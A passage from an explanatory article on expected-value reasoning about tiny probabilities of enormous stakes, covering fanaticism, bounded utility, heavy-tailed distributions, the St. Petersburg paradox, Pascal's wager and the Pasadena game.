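# Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes in expected-value reasoning about catastrophe

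## Expected value and the choice between safe bets and long shots

Expected-value reasoning is a method of choosing between options with uncertain results. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the products. Under this method, the best option is the one with the largest sum. For everyday risks, the method agrees fairly well with common sense. They conflict when one option carries a minute chance of an enormous result, and decision theorists have disagreed for three centuries about which to follow in such cases.

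Suppose a philanthropist can fund only one of two projects. The first will save 1,000 lives for certain. The second has one chance in a billion of saving 10¹⁵ lives (a million billion, most of them in the distant future) and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the second is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹, or 1,000,000 lives, so by this measure it is a thousand times better than the first. Yet if the philanthropist picks it, there is a 99.9999999% probability that it will save nobody and that the 1,000 people the first project would have saved will die. Philosophers call the first option a safe bet and the second a long shot, and many people who understand the arithmetic still prefer the safe bet.

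People become more reluctant to choose the long shot as its odds lengthen. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either pay for bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or support research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has some tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A donor who maximizes expected value must fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people. The same is true if the number of future lives is finite but large enough. Wilkinson defends such choices but admits to finding them counterintuitive. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) compares a guaranteed 100 years of happiness with a gamble that offers a one-in-10¹⁰⁰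 chance of an even better life and otherwise brings instant death. Tarsney expects that most people would choose the 100 years, however good the better life was.

There is disagreement about how much such reactions should count. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people handled small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk at all. Such findings are a reason to distrust anyone's intuitive sense of how small one in a billion is. But they don't show that refusing the long shot is a mistake, since someone who understood the odds perfectly could also refuse it.

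### What the rule assumes

If an option can lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and their probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Calculating expected value requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank. The zero point and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them never alters which option has the highest expected value. The sum must also exist, as it always does for a finite list of outcomes with finite values. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum may not be finite, as in the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

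A common defence of the rule is that results tend towards their average in the long run. This works for insurers, who hold thousands or millions of policies, but it gives little support to a gamble that will almost surely never succeed in anyone's lifetime. If the philanthropist faced the same choice a billion times, with independent odds each time, the safe bets would save 10¹² lives in total, while the long shots would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once and so of saving at least 10¹⁵. But nobody faces such a choice a billion times, and over a hundred repetitions the chance of even one success is one in ten million.

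Another defence starts from the equal worth of lives. On this view, if saving 1,000 people is 1,000 times as good as saving one, then a given chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 1,000 times as much as the same chance of saving one. So if a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one person is worth even a fraction of a penny, the same chance of saving enough people is worth more than any given sum. The weak point is the step from the worth of lives to the worth of chances, because someone can hold that every life counts equally and still deny that a gamble's value must grow in proportion to its prize.

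### Value and utility

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, permits that denial. It replaces each outcome's value with a number called its utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Better outcomes must have higher utilities, but the utilities need not be proportional to how good the outcomes are. Expected-value maximization is the special case in which they are proportional.

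Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare saving 10 lives for sure with an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Both options save 10 lives in expectation, so an expected-value maximizer must be indifferent between them, which is what it means to be risk-neutral. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved will prefer the sure 10, because √10 is about 3.162 and the average of √9 and √11 is about 3.158. This agent is risk-averse because each further life saved adds less utility than the one before.

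The table below applies three utility functions to the philanthropist's choice. Each one rises with every additional life saved, so expected-utility theory permits all three. The last column gives the number of lives at which a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them would have higher expected utility than the safe bet.

| Utility of saving n lives | Safe bet (1,000 lives for certain) | Long shot (10¹⁵ lives, one chance in a billion) | Prize needed for the long shot to win |
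|---|---|---|---|
| n (expected value) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | More than 10¹² lives |
| √n | 31.6 | 0.0316 | More than 10²¹ lives |
| n / (n + 1,000,000) | 0.000999 | About 0.000000001 | No number is enough |

The square-root agent takes the safe bet by a wide margin, but it would take the long shot if the prize exceeded 10²¹ lives, because square roots grow slowly but without limit. The function in the bottom row is bounded, so its utility never reaches 1, however many lives the agent saves. A one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is therefore worth less than one billionth, and this agent prefers a sure 1,000 lives to every gamble whose chance of success is below about one in a thousand. Ordinary risk aversion only increases the prize needed to make the long shot worth taking, and an expected-utility maximizer needs a bounded utility function to reject it however large the prize.

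Utility can have a ceiling even if value has none. An agent might agree that saving two billion people is twice as good as saving one billion, and still have a utility function that assigns the two outcomes nearly the same utility. Such an agent is averse to risk in value itself.

### Why moral value may have no upper limit

Whether expected-value maximizers must sometimes prefer long shots to safe bets depends on whether value is bounded, since they have no separate utility function that could limit how much enormous stakes count. The usual argument that value is unbounded has two premises. The first is that each additional good life makes the world better by an amount that depends on what that life is like, not on how many others there are. The second is that there is no largest possible population. Together they imply that enough good lives will exceed any level of value. The second premise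 is about possible worlds, since the actual universe may have room for only so many people.

Wilkinson works with totalism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. This view sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas point out that utilitarians can reach the same conclusion without appealing to the creation of new people, because on their view improving n lives by a fixed amount is n times as good as improving one. Giving priority to the badly off, or caring about equality, does not by itself introduce a limit. Wilkinson argues that even a theory concerned only with average welfare leaves value unbounded, because a population could include a blissful life long enough to pull the average above any given figure.

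The premise of constant contributions is the most open to challenge. Perhaps extra years matter less and less to a person who has already lived for thousands, a view that Beckstead and Thomas doubt but take seriously. This seems less plausible when the extra years go to different people, since each of them has only one life. It seems less plausible still for suffering, because a limit on how bad things can get would mean that, past some point, another million years of misery made almost no difference. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe.

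### Dominance, transitivity and fanaticism

Some gambles can be compared without taking a view about risk. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose the results of two rescue plans depend on a fair coin toss. Plan A saves 500 people on heads and nobody on tails, while plan B saves 400 people on tails and nobody on heads. Each plan has a 50% chance of saving at least 400 people, but only plan A can save 500, so A dominates B. B would turn out better if the coin landed tails, but dominance depends only on the probability of reaching each level, not on which event leads there. A has the higher expected utility under every utility function that rises with the number of lives saved, and the principle that one should prefer a dominant option is among the least disputed in decision theory.

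The philanthropist cannot use dominance to choose between the two options, because each gives the better chance of reaching some levels of value. The safe bet is certain to save at least 1,000 people, while the long shot will almost certainly save fewer. But only the long shot could save more than 1,000, with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵. The philanthropist therefore needs a further principle.

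Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It only links comparisons someone has already made, but applying it repeatedly can commit them to preferring long shots. If each gamble in a chain is slightly riskier than the one before but offers a far larger prize, someone who thinks every step is an improvement must also think the last gamble is better than the first, however small the chance of winning has become.

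Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's formulation, is the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance of V at that probability, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same claim recklessness. The stakes are always finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, where the prize is an infinitely good afterlife. Fanaticism does not specify how large V must be, so someone could turn down the philanthropist's long shot and still be a fanatic, as the square-root agent is, if some larger prize would change the decision.

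If value is unbounded, an expected-value maximizer has to be a fanatic, preferring a tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure gain. For any sure gain v and any probability p above zero, some outcome is worth more than v/p, so a chance p of that outcome has an expected value greater than v. For example, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰³ lives has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Beckstead and Thomas show that expected-value maximization does not lead to fanaticism if value has a ceiling.

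Fanaticism can also apply to losses. A negative fanatic, in Tarsney's terms, will accept a certain bad outcome to avoid a tiny probability of something sufficiently worse. Tarsney also notes that one can disagree with fanatics by claiming either that rationality forbids their preferences or only that it does not require them.

### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

Catastrophic risks raise these puzzles in practice. Asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide strike the Earth about once in 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in any given century is below one in a million, but an impact could end human civilization. Climate change will probably be serious but survivable, with a small chance that feedbacks such as melting permafrost cause extreme warming. The money needed to guard against either risk could instead save lives now with far more confidence. The probability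 of nuclear war over a century, by contrast, may be quite substantial, but one diplomat or donor can have only a tiny effect on it.

Tarsney argues that most real decisions resemble the nuclear case. The table below adapts one of Tarsney's examples, in which the safe bet adds 1 unit of value whatever else happens and the long shot slightly raises the chance of a 2,000-unit prize.

| | Prize comes anyway | Prize comes only through the long shot | No prize either way | Expected value |
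|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small probability** | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | |
| Safe bet | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | – | 2,000 | 0 | 2 |
| **Small difference in probability** | 49.95% | 0.1% | 49.95% | |
| Safe bet | 2,001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Long shot | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,001 |

In the upper choice, the prize is out of reach unless the agent takes the long shot, and very unlikely even then. In the lower choice, the long shot raises the prize's probability from 49.95% to 50.05%. The long shot's advantage in expected value is 1 unit in both. Voting resembles the lower choice, because a candidate is never certain to lose without one particular vote, and the vote only slightly raises a probability that was already somewhere in the middle. Work against human extinction has the same structure, because extinction is neither certain to happen if a given donor does nothing nor certain to be averted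 if the donor gives. Tarsney adds that the table may oversimplify extinction. If history is sensitive enough to small disturbances, every choice a person makes might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

People tend to describe votes and donations as tiny chances of making a huge difference, which makes the choice in the lower half of the table sound like the one in the upper half. Tarsney thinks this emphasis is wrong, because how well things turn out should matter, not how much of the result one can take credit for. The way the options are described also matters to anyone who hopes to avoid long shots by ignoring improbable events. In the lower half of the table, such a person could ignore the middle column, which accounts for the long shot's whole advantage. But Tarsney's original version of the example has only two columns, with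 probabilities of 49.95% and 50.05%. The safe bet yields 2,001 in the first and 1 in the second, while the long shot yields 0 and 2,000. Each option still leads to the same amounts with the same overall probabilities, but this version has no improbable event to ignore.

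## Why a vanishing probability times a growing stake has no fixed value

The philanthropist's long shot had one probability and one prize, so its expected value was their product. Multiplying any probability above zero by any finite prize gives a definite number. Calling the chance of an enormous outcome practically zero and the stakes practically infinite does not, because zero times infinity has no fixed value. The result depends on how fast the probability shrinks as the stake grows. A gamble with infinitely many possible prizes raises a further problem, because its expected value is a sum of infinitely many products, which can be infinite even if each product is small.

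### Products along a path

Suppose a prize grows while its probability halves at every step, so that the probability is 2⁻ⁿ after n steps. The table shows this probability multiplied by three different prizes.

| Step n | Probability 2⁻ⁿ | Product if the prize is n | Product if the prize is 2ⁿ | Product if the prize is 3ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0098 | 1 | 58 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 0.000019 | 1 | 3,325 |
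| 50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.00000000000004 | 1 | 638 million |

The probability tends to zero and the prize grows without limit in all three cases, but the product tends to 0 in the first, stays at 1 in the second and grows without limit in the third. A prize of 7 × 2ⁿ would keep the product at 7, and any other positive number is possible in the same way. If the prize alternates between 1.5 × 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ, the product alternates between 1.5 and 1 and has no limit. Mathematicians call 0 × ∞ an indeterminate form because the limits of the two factors do not determine the limit of their product. Specifying how both factors change usually determines how the product behaves.

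It also matters which factor moves first. If the prize stays at 10¹⁵ lives while its probability shrinks, the product falls from 1,000,000 lives at one in a billion to a single life at one in 10¹⁵, and then towards zero. If the probability stays at one in a billion while the prize grows, the product exceeds every limit. Writing p for the probability and V for the prize, and taking the inner limit first,

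lim(V→∞) lim(p→0) pV = 0, but lim(p→0) lim(V→∞) pV = ∞.

The definition of fanaticism uses the second order. For any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to outweigh the sure gain. For someone who maximizes expected value, it is also true that for any prize, however large, some probability is small enough to make the sure gain better. The two claims are consistent, so an argument from enormous stakes is incomplete without an account of how quickly the probability falls as the stake rises. If a prize of size V has probability 1/V², its expected value falls as V grows, whereas with probability 1/√V it rises.

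### From single products to whole distributions

Most uncertain quantities have many possible values, and their expected value takes in all of them. For a quantity X that is never negative, there is a convenient formula:

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > x) dx.

Here E[X] is the expected value, or mean, and P(X > x) is the probability that X exceeds x. The formula counts each unit of the prize once, weighted by the chance that the prize is at least that large. Suppose a ticket pays 1 or 3 with equal probability. The first unit is certain, and the second and third each have a probability of ½, so the expected value is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, which is also the average of 1 and 3. (Gambles that mix infinitely many gains and losses need more care, since their sums may have no definite value.)

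Now suppose that X is at least 1 and that P(X > x) = x⁻ᵃ for every x from 1 upwards. The number a controls how quickly large values become rare. The chance that X exceeds 1,000 is one in a million if a = 2, one in a thousand if a = 1, and about one in 32 if a = ½. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare only slowly as they grow, and the tail is heavier when a is smaller. The formula gives

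E[X] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x⁻ᵃ dx,

where the 1 comes from the stretch between 0 and 1. If a is greater than 1, this equals a/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, it is infinite.

One way to get a finite answer in every case is to truncate the distribution at some largest value N. The table does this by counting every value above N as N.

| Tail | Mean with a cap at N | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 2 − 1/N | 1.999999 | 1.999999999999 |
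| a = 1 | 1 + ln N | 14.8 | 28.6 |
| a = ½ | 2√N − 1 | 1,999 | 1,999,999 |

With a = 2, making the cap a million times larger changes the mean by less than a millionth. With a = 1 the mean nearly doubles, and with a = ½ it becomes about a thousand times larger. So if a is 1 or less, the choice of cap determines the mean, and an analyst could get any figure above 1 by adjusting the cap. The mean is far more sensitive to the cap with a = ½ than with a = 1, however. A cap of 10¹⁰⁰ gives a mean of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with a = ½, but only 231 with a = 1.

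The mean also depends on how an analyst treats values above N. Counting them as zero instead of N lowers the mean by exactly 1 if a = 1, but cuts it roughly in half if a = ½, because so much of the total came from values capped at N.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that distributions with infinite means are very sensitive to whether the upper limit is really infinite or only something like 10¹⁰⁰. Ord does not think this makes them unrealistic, since every value they can take is finite. People often replace them with thinner-tailed distributions that are easier to work with, but Ord warns that these systematically underestimate extreme events. A cap therefore needs its own justification, such as a physical limit on the quantity, because making the calculation possible is not evidence that larger values cannot occur.

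A finite mean does not remove the problem in practice either. If a = 1.01, the mean is 101, but capping values at a trillion reduces it to about 25. Three quarters of the expected value thus depends on values above a trillion, which have a probability of less than one in a trillion.

### When every product is small but the sum is infinite

When a = 1, the mean of X is infinite, even though multiplying a stake by the chance that X exceeds it always gives 1. The chance that X exceeds a thousand is one in a thousand, and the chance that it exceeds a trillion is one in a trillion, so checking the possible stakes one at a time would never reveal a product large enough to cause concern. The mean adds up contributions from every scale. The stretch from 1 to 2 contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does the stretch from a trillion to two trillion. There are infinitely many such doublings, so the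 total is infinite.

The mean can be infinite even when the product of size and probability shrinks towards zero. Suppose the size X is at least e (about 2.72) and P(X > x) = 1/(x ln x) for x ≥ e. The product is then 1/ln x, which tends to zero. If X is capped at N, its mean is e + ln(ln N), which grows without limit as N increases, but so slowly that it is only about 8.2 when N is 10¹⁰⁰. The mean is finite only if the total area under the curve of P(X > x) is finite, and lowering the probability of each claim in proportion to its size does not guarantee this.

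Tails like these can come from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a civilization faces a constant risk of ending, at a rate of r per year. Its expected lifetime is 1/r years, which is finite for any rate above zero. But if nobody knows the rate, and every value between zero and 1% a year seems equally likely, Ord points out that the expected lifetime is infinite. The chance of surviving at least t years is the average of e⁻ʳᵗ over the possible rates. For large t this average is close to 100/t, which falls off like the tail with a = 1. The expected lifetime is about 980 years if the calculation stops at a million years, and about 2,360 years if it stops at a trillion.

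### The St. Petersburg game

Mathematicians met this problem in a game of chance long before they had a general theory of heavy tails. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French author on games of chance, about a player who throws a die until it shows a six. The player receives one coin if the six comes on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Their letters appear in Richard Pulskamp's translation, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but did not work it out.

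Bernoulli then calculated the value of the game, x. The player has a one-in-six chance of winning one coin immediately, and otherwise faces the same game with every prize doubled, so x = (1 + 5 × 2x)/6. This gives x = −¼, which is absurd for a game in which the player can't lose money. The algebra is invalid here because x is not finite. Each term in the sum is five thirds of the one before, so the terms grow without limit, as they did when the prize was 3ⁿ. Bernoulli called the expectation "more than infinity", and concluded that a fair valuation should ignore very improbable cases.

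In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed a simpler version with a coin. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), which came out in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy and gave the game its name. In the form now standard, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected value is

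½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite number. By this measure a player should pay any price for a single game. Yet the player has a 50% chance of winning only $2, a 75% chance of winning no more than $4, and just one chance in 512 of winning over $1,000. Daniel Bernoulli, whose prizes were half as large, thought that any reasonable person would gladly sell the right to play for twenty ducats.

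Every prize is finite, and only the sum that gives the expected value is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that it is therefore a mistake to dismiss the game on the ground that nobody could pay out an infinite amount. The chance of winning more than 2ⁿ dollars is 2⁻ⁿ, so the game is a coin-tossing counterpart of the tail with a = 1.

#### A bank with a limit

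A limit on the bank's funds makes the game's expected value finite. Suppose the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays that amount if the first heads comes after toss 40. The first forty terms still contribute $1 each. The chance of needing more than forty tosses is 2⁻⁴⁰, which multiplied by the maximum prize adds one more dollar, so the game is worth $41. A bank about a trillion times richer, with 2⁸⁰ dollars, would raise its value only to $81. Cramer made a similar calculation in 1728. He supposed that wealth beyond 2²⁴ coins would bring him no further benefit, and found that the game, with a first prize of one coin, was worth 13 coins.

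The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought such a limit solved the problem, since anyone who offers the game must be lying about the size of their bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies. The bank doesn't need unlimited funds in advance, because it can raise the finite sum it owes once the coin has landed. The prizes could also be experiences or days in heaven instead of money. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson add that a player who thinks there is any chance above zero that the bank will keep its promise must still assign the offer an infinite expected value, rather than $41 or any other finite figure.

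Hájek and Harris Nover even use truncation to argue that the infinite valuation is right. A game that stops after eleven tosses is worth more than one that stops after ten, and the values of these shortened games rise without limit as tosses are added. The full game is at least as good as every shortened version, so it must be worth any finite price. This argument assumes that the full game is available. A player who is sure that the bank has at most 2⁴⁰ dollars has no reason to pay more than $41. There are good grounds for believing in some limit on money, but it is harder to find one for moral value if each additional good life adds as much value as the last.

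#### Menger's larger prizes

Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to replace money with its utility, which he took to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth. For a player who owns nothing, doubling a prize then adds only a fixed amount of utility, so a prize of 2ⁿ has a utility proportional to n and adds an amount proportional to n/2ⁿ to the expected utility. These amounts are the products from the first column of the earlier table, and their sum is finite. On this account, the game with a first prize of one ducat is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone with a hundred, and about six to someone with a thousand. Cramer had suggested using the square root of the prize instead, which made the game worth slightly less than three coins.

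Both solutions still give a finite value if the prizes grow somewhat faster than in the original game, for example as 3ⁿ. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives an example with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on, each the square of the last. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + … An agent whose utility is the square root of the prize has the same problem with prizes of 4ⁿ.

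The method works for any utility function with no upper limit. For each toss n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If the game offers that prize for a first heads on toss n, every term in the sum is at least 1. A utility function with a ceiling prevents this, because an average of utilities can't exceed the ceiling. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) therefore presents Menger's result as an equivalence, in which a gambler puts a finite price on every such game exactly when the utility function is bounded.

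The physicist Ole Peters disputes Menger's conclusion. Menger's own example paid w × exp(2ⁿ) − w, where w is the player's wealth. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters argues that logarithmic utility never recommends paying one's entire fortune, because the calculation has no defined result at that price. If the number of tosses has any limit, the expected gain and the cost balance at some price below the player's total wealth. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) traces the mistake to a questionable step in Bernoulli's mathematics, which Menger adopted.

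Menger's example is a poor one because its smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so any ticket costing less than that wealth brings a sure profit. This is easy to fix by having the game pay nothing unless the first twenty tosses are all tails, and Menger's prizes after that. The chance of winning anything is then less than one in a million, but the expected logarithm of the player's wealth is still infinite at every price below the player's whole fortune. A player with $1 million who maximizes that expectation would have to accept a price of $999,999 for the ticket. Limiting the number of tosses makes the calculation finite, as Peters says, but the acceptable price then depends on the limit, just as the value of the original game depended on the size of the bank.

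## Gambles whose expected value is infinite or undefined

Pascal's wager has an infinitely good outcome, whereas the prizes in the St. Petersburg game are all finite. In the *Pensées* (1670), the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who thinks God might exist should live a religious life, however small the chance. Wagering for God here means permanently taking up a believer's way of life in the hope of coming to believe. The table shows the choice as Chen and Rubio (2020) set it out in *Surreal Decisions*. The finite numbers are only illustrative.

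| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 10 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 5 | 10 | Between 5 and 10 |

If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + 10(1 − p). In the usual arithmetic of infinity, p × ∞ = ∞ for every p above zero, and adding a finite number to ∞ still gives ∞. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility whether p is 50% or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

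### When every act scores equally well

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), Hájek develops an objection that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff raised in the 1980s. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is still ∞. The same is true of rolling a die and wagering for God only if it lands on six, or of wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies.

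The same problem arises without a coin or a die. A person who goes out for a beer, or even takes up devil worship, may still end up devout. If the chance of that is above zero, the act has infinite expected utility. Every act then ties for best, and Pascal's calculation gives no reason to choose a religious life over any other.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act with the highest probability of salvation. Hájek finds this plausible but points out that it adds a new principle to Pascal's premises. The rule also leaves other ties unbroken. Chen and Rubio describe three bets on a fair coin, all of which pay ∞ on heads. On tails, one pays 10,000, another pays nothing and the third costs 10,000. Each bet has a 50% chance of the infinite prize and an expected utility of ∞, yet the one that pays 10,000 on tails is plainly the best.

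If tails instead brings an infinite loss, the expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined even if the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, although anyone would prefer that coin to one with a 10% chance. Tarsney notes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) that an option with any chance of both an infinite gain and an infinite loss can't be compared with anything else by its expectation. This is a serious problem for Pascal's argument, since a person who takes one god seriously can hardly rule out another who punishes that god's followers.

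### Zero times infinity

A committed atheist might avoid the wager by giving God's existence a probability of exactly zero. The expected utility of wagering for God then contains the product 0 × ∞. Measure theory, which underlies modern probability theory, sets this product to 0 by convention. An infinite payoff with probability zero therefore adds nothing to an expected value, and for the atheist both rows of the table have an expected utility of 10.

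The convention determines the result only when the probability is exactly zero. At any probability above zero, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, wagering for God has infinite expected utility. The convention also does not give a limit for the product of a shrinking probability and a growing stake.

It also leaves open whether a rational person may give God's existence a probability of zero. Many philosophers accept a principle called regularity, under which only contradictions get probability zero. But mathematicians often give zero probability to things that can happen. A dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board has zero probability of hitting any particular point, but it will hit some point. Under the convention, a free ticket that pays an infinite prize if the dart hits one chosen point is worth nothing, even though its holder risks nothing and might win the prize.

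### The Pasadena game

A gamble can lack an expected value even if all its payoffs are finite. One example is the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004) describe in *Vexing expectations*. It is a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which gains alternate with losses. If the first heads comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n dollars, and the player must pay if this is negative.

| Toss of first heads | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
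|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $6.40 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 |

The total of the last column depends on the order in which you add its numbers. Adding them from the top gives 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … = ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes 69 cents look like a fair price.

| Order of addition | Total |
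|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss, and so on | ln 2, or about 0.69 |
| One gain, then two losses | ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| Four gains, then one loss | 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 |

Any other total is possible too. To reach 2, for example, we add gains until the total passes 2, which takes the first eight (1 + ⅓ + … + 1/15 is about 2.02). We then add the first loss, which brings the total down to 1.52. Thirteen more gains take it just above 2 again, and the next loss is −¼. Repeating this uses every gain and every loss, and the total converges to 2 because the individual gains and losses shrink towards zero. The remaining terms can always bring the total back across 2, since the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity.

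Mathematicians call a series conditionally convergent if it has a finite sum but would add up to infinity if its negative terms were made positive. In the nineteenth century Bernhard Riemann proved that rearranging such a series can produce any total. If the sum stays finite when the negative terms are made positive, the order makes no difference, and the expected value is well defined.

An expected value is supposed to depend only on the payoffs and their probabilities, not on the order in which they are listed, even if the order of the tosses seems natural. The player gets only one of the outcomes, so a wheel with a sector for each outcome, sized in proportion to its probability, would offer the same gamble however the sectors were arranged. *Putting Expectations in Order* defends the opposite view, that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. Someone who took that view might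 value the coin version at 69 cents and a wheel with four losses after each gain at zero. They would then pay 50 cents to exchange the wheel for the coin, even though both offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

Truncation does not identify a correct order either. If an analyst ignores gains and losses above a shared size limit, the expected value approaches ln 2 as that limit rises. If the limit on losses is instead the square of the limit on gains, the expected value approaches (ln 2)/2 as both limits rise.

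A plan that includes a one-in-a-trillion chance of having to play the Pasadena game also has no expected value, because dividing every term by a trillion still leaves a conditionally convergent series. Mark Colyvan argued that the decision about whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover, in *Perplexing expectations*, reply that the question makes sense and that further axioms about preference might determine an answer.

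### One dollar more in every outcome

The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with one dollar added to every payoff, so it pays $3, −$1, $3.67, −$3 and so on. Its series is still conditionally convergent, so it too has no expected value. Anyone who wants more money should still prefer it to the Pasadena game, because it pays exactly one dollar more on every sequence of tosses. Dominance can therefore rank two games that have no expected value. The St. Petersburg game also dominates the Pasadena game, since its payoff of 2ⁿ is never less than the Pasadena game's gain or loss of 2ⁿ/n.

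The standard axioms of decision theory do not guarantee even these rankings. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) discusses a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with the axioms. A person could therefore satisfy all the axioms and still value the Pasadena game above the other two. Adding dominance as a separate requirement would rule this out, but it would not determine whether the Pasadena game is better or worse than a sure 50 cents, because neither option dominates the other.

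### Averages over many plays

In 2008 Kenny Easwaran showed that the Pasadena game has what he called a weak expectation. A game has a weak expectation of v if, for any margin around v, the probability that the average payoff lies within that margin approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. The weak expectation is ln 2 for the Pasadena game and 1 + ln 2, or about $1.69, for the Altadena game.

An ordinary expected value gives a stronger guarantee. With probability 1, the average payoff eventually comes within any given margin of it and stays there. In the Pasadena game, the average is very likely to be close to ln 2 after any particular large number of plays, but rare, enormous payoffs will keep pushing it far above and far below that value, however long the player continues. The St. Petersburg game has no weak expectation, because its average payoff tends to keep rising with more plays.

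Using weak expectations as prices means assuming that the results of many plays are a good guide to the value of a single play. That assumption is at least as doubtful here as for ordinary long shots. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen deny that weak expectations have normative force in the standard framework and argue for bounded utilities instead.

### Differences between paired outcomes

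Colyvan's relative expectation compares two options directly. For each possible state of the world, it takes the difference between their payoffs and multiplies it by the probability of that state. It then adds up the results:

relative expectation of A over B = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

The Altadena game always pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game, so the probability-weighted differences sum to 1 in any order. By this method, the St. Petersburg game is infinitely better than either game or any sure amount. But the method cannot set a price for the Pasadena game, because subtracting a fixed sum from every payoff leaves a series whose total still depends on the order of its terms.

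Relative expectation also requires a way of pairing outcomes. Two St. Petersburg games played on the same coin tosses always pay the same, so their relative expectation is zero. If each game has its own coin, the relative expectation is undefined, because the expected amount by which each game beats the other is infinite. The same happens if the Altadena and Pasadena games use different coins. Stochastic dominance still favours the Altadena game, because it depends only on each game's chance of paying at least a given amount.

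### Infinite numbers that differ in size

Chen and Rubio replace the single symbol ∞ with surreal numbers, a system that the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. The system contains all the real numbers, along with infinite numbers and infinitesimals. For example, the infinite number ω is larger than every real number, and the infinitesimal 1/ω is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The ordinary rules of arithmetic apply, so ω + 1 is larger than ω, ω/2 is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

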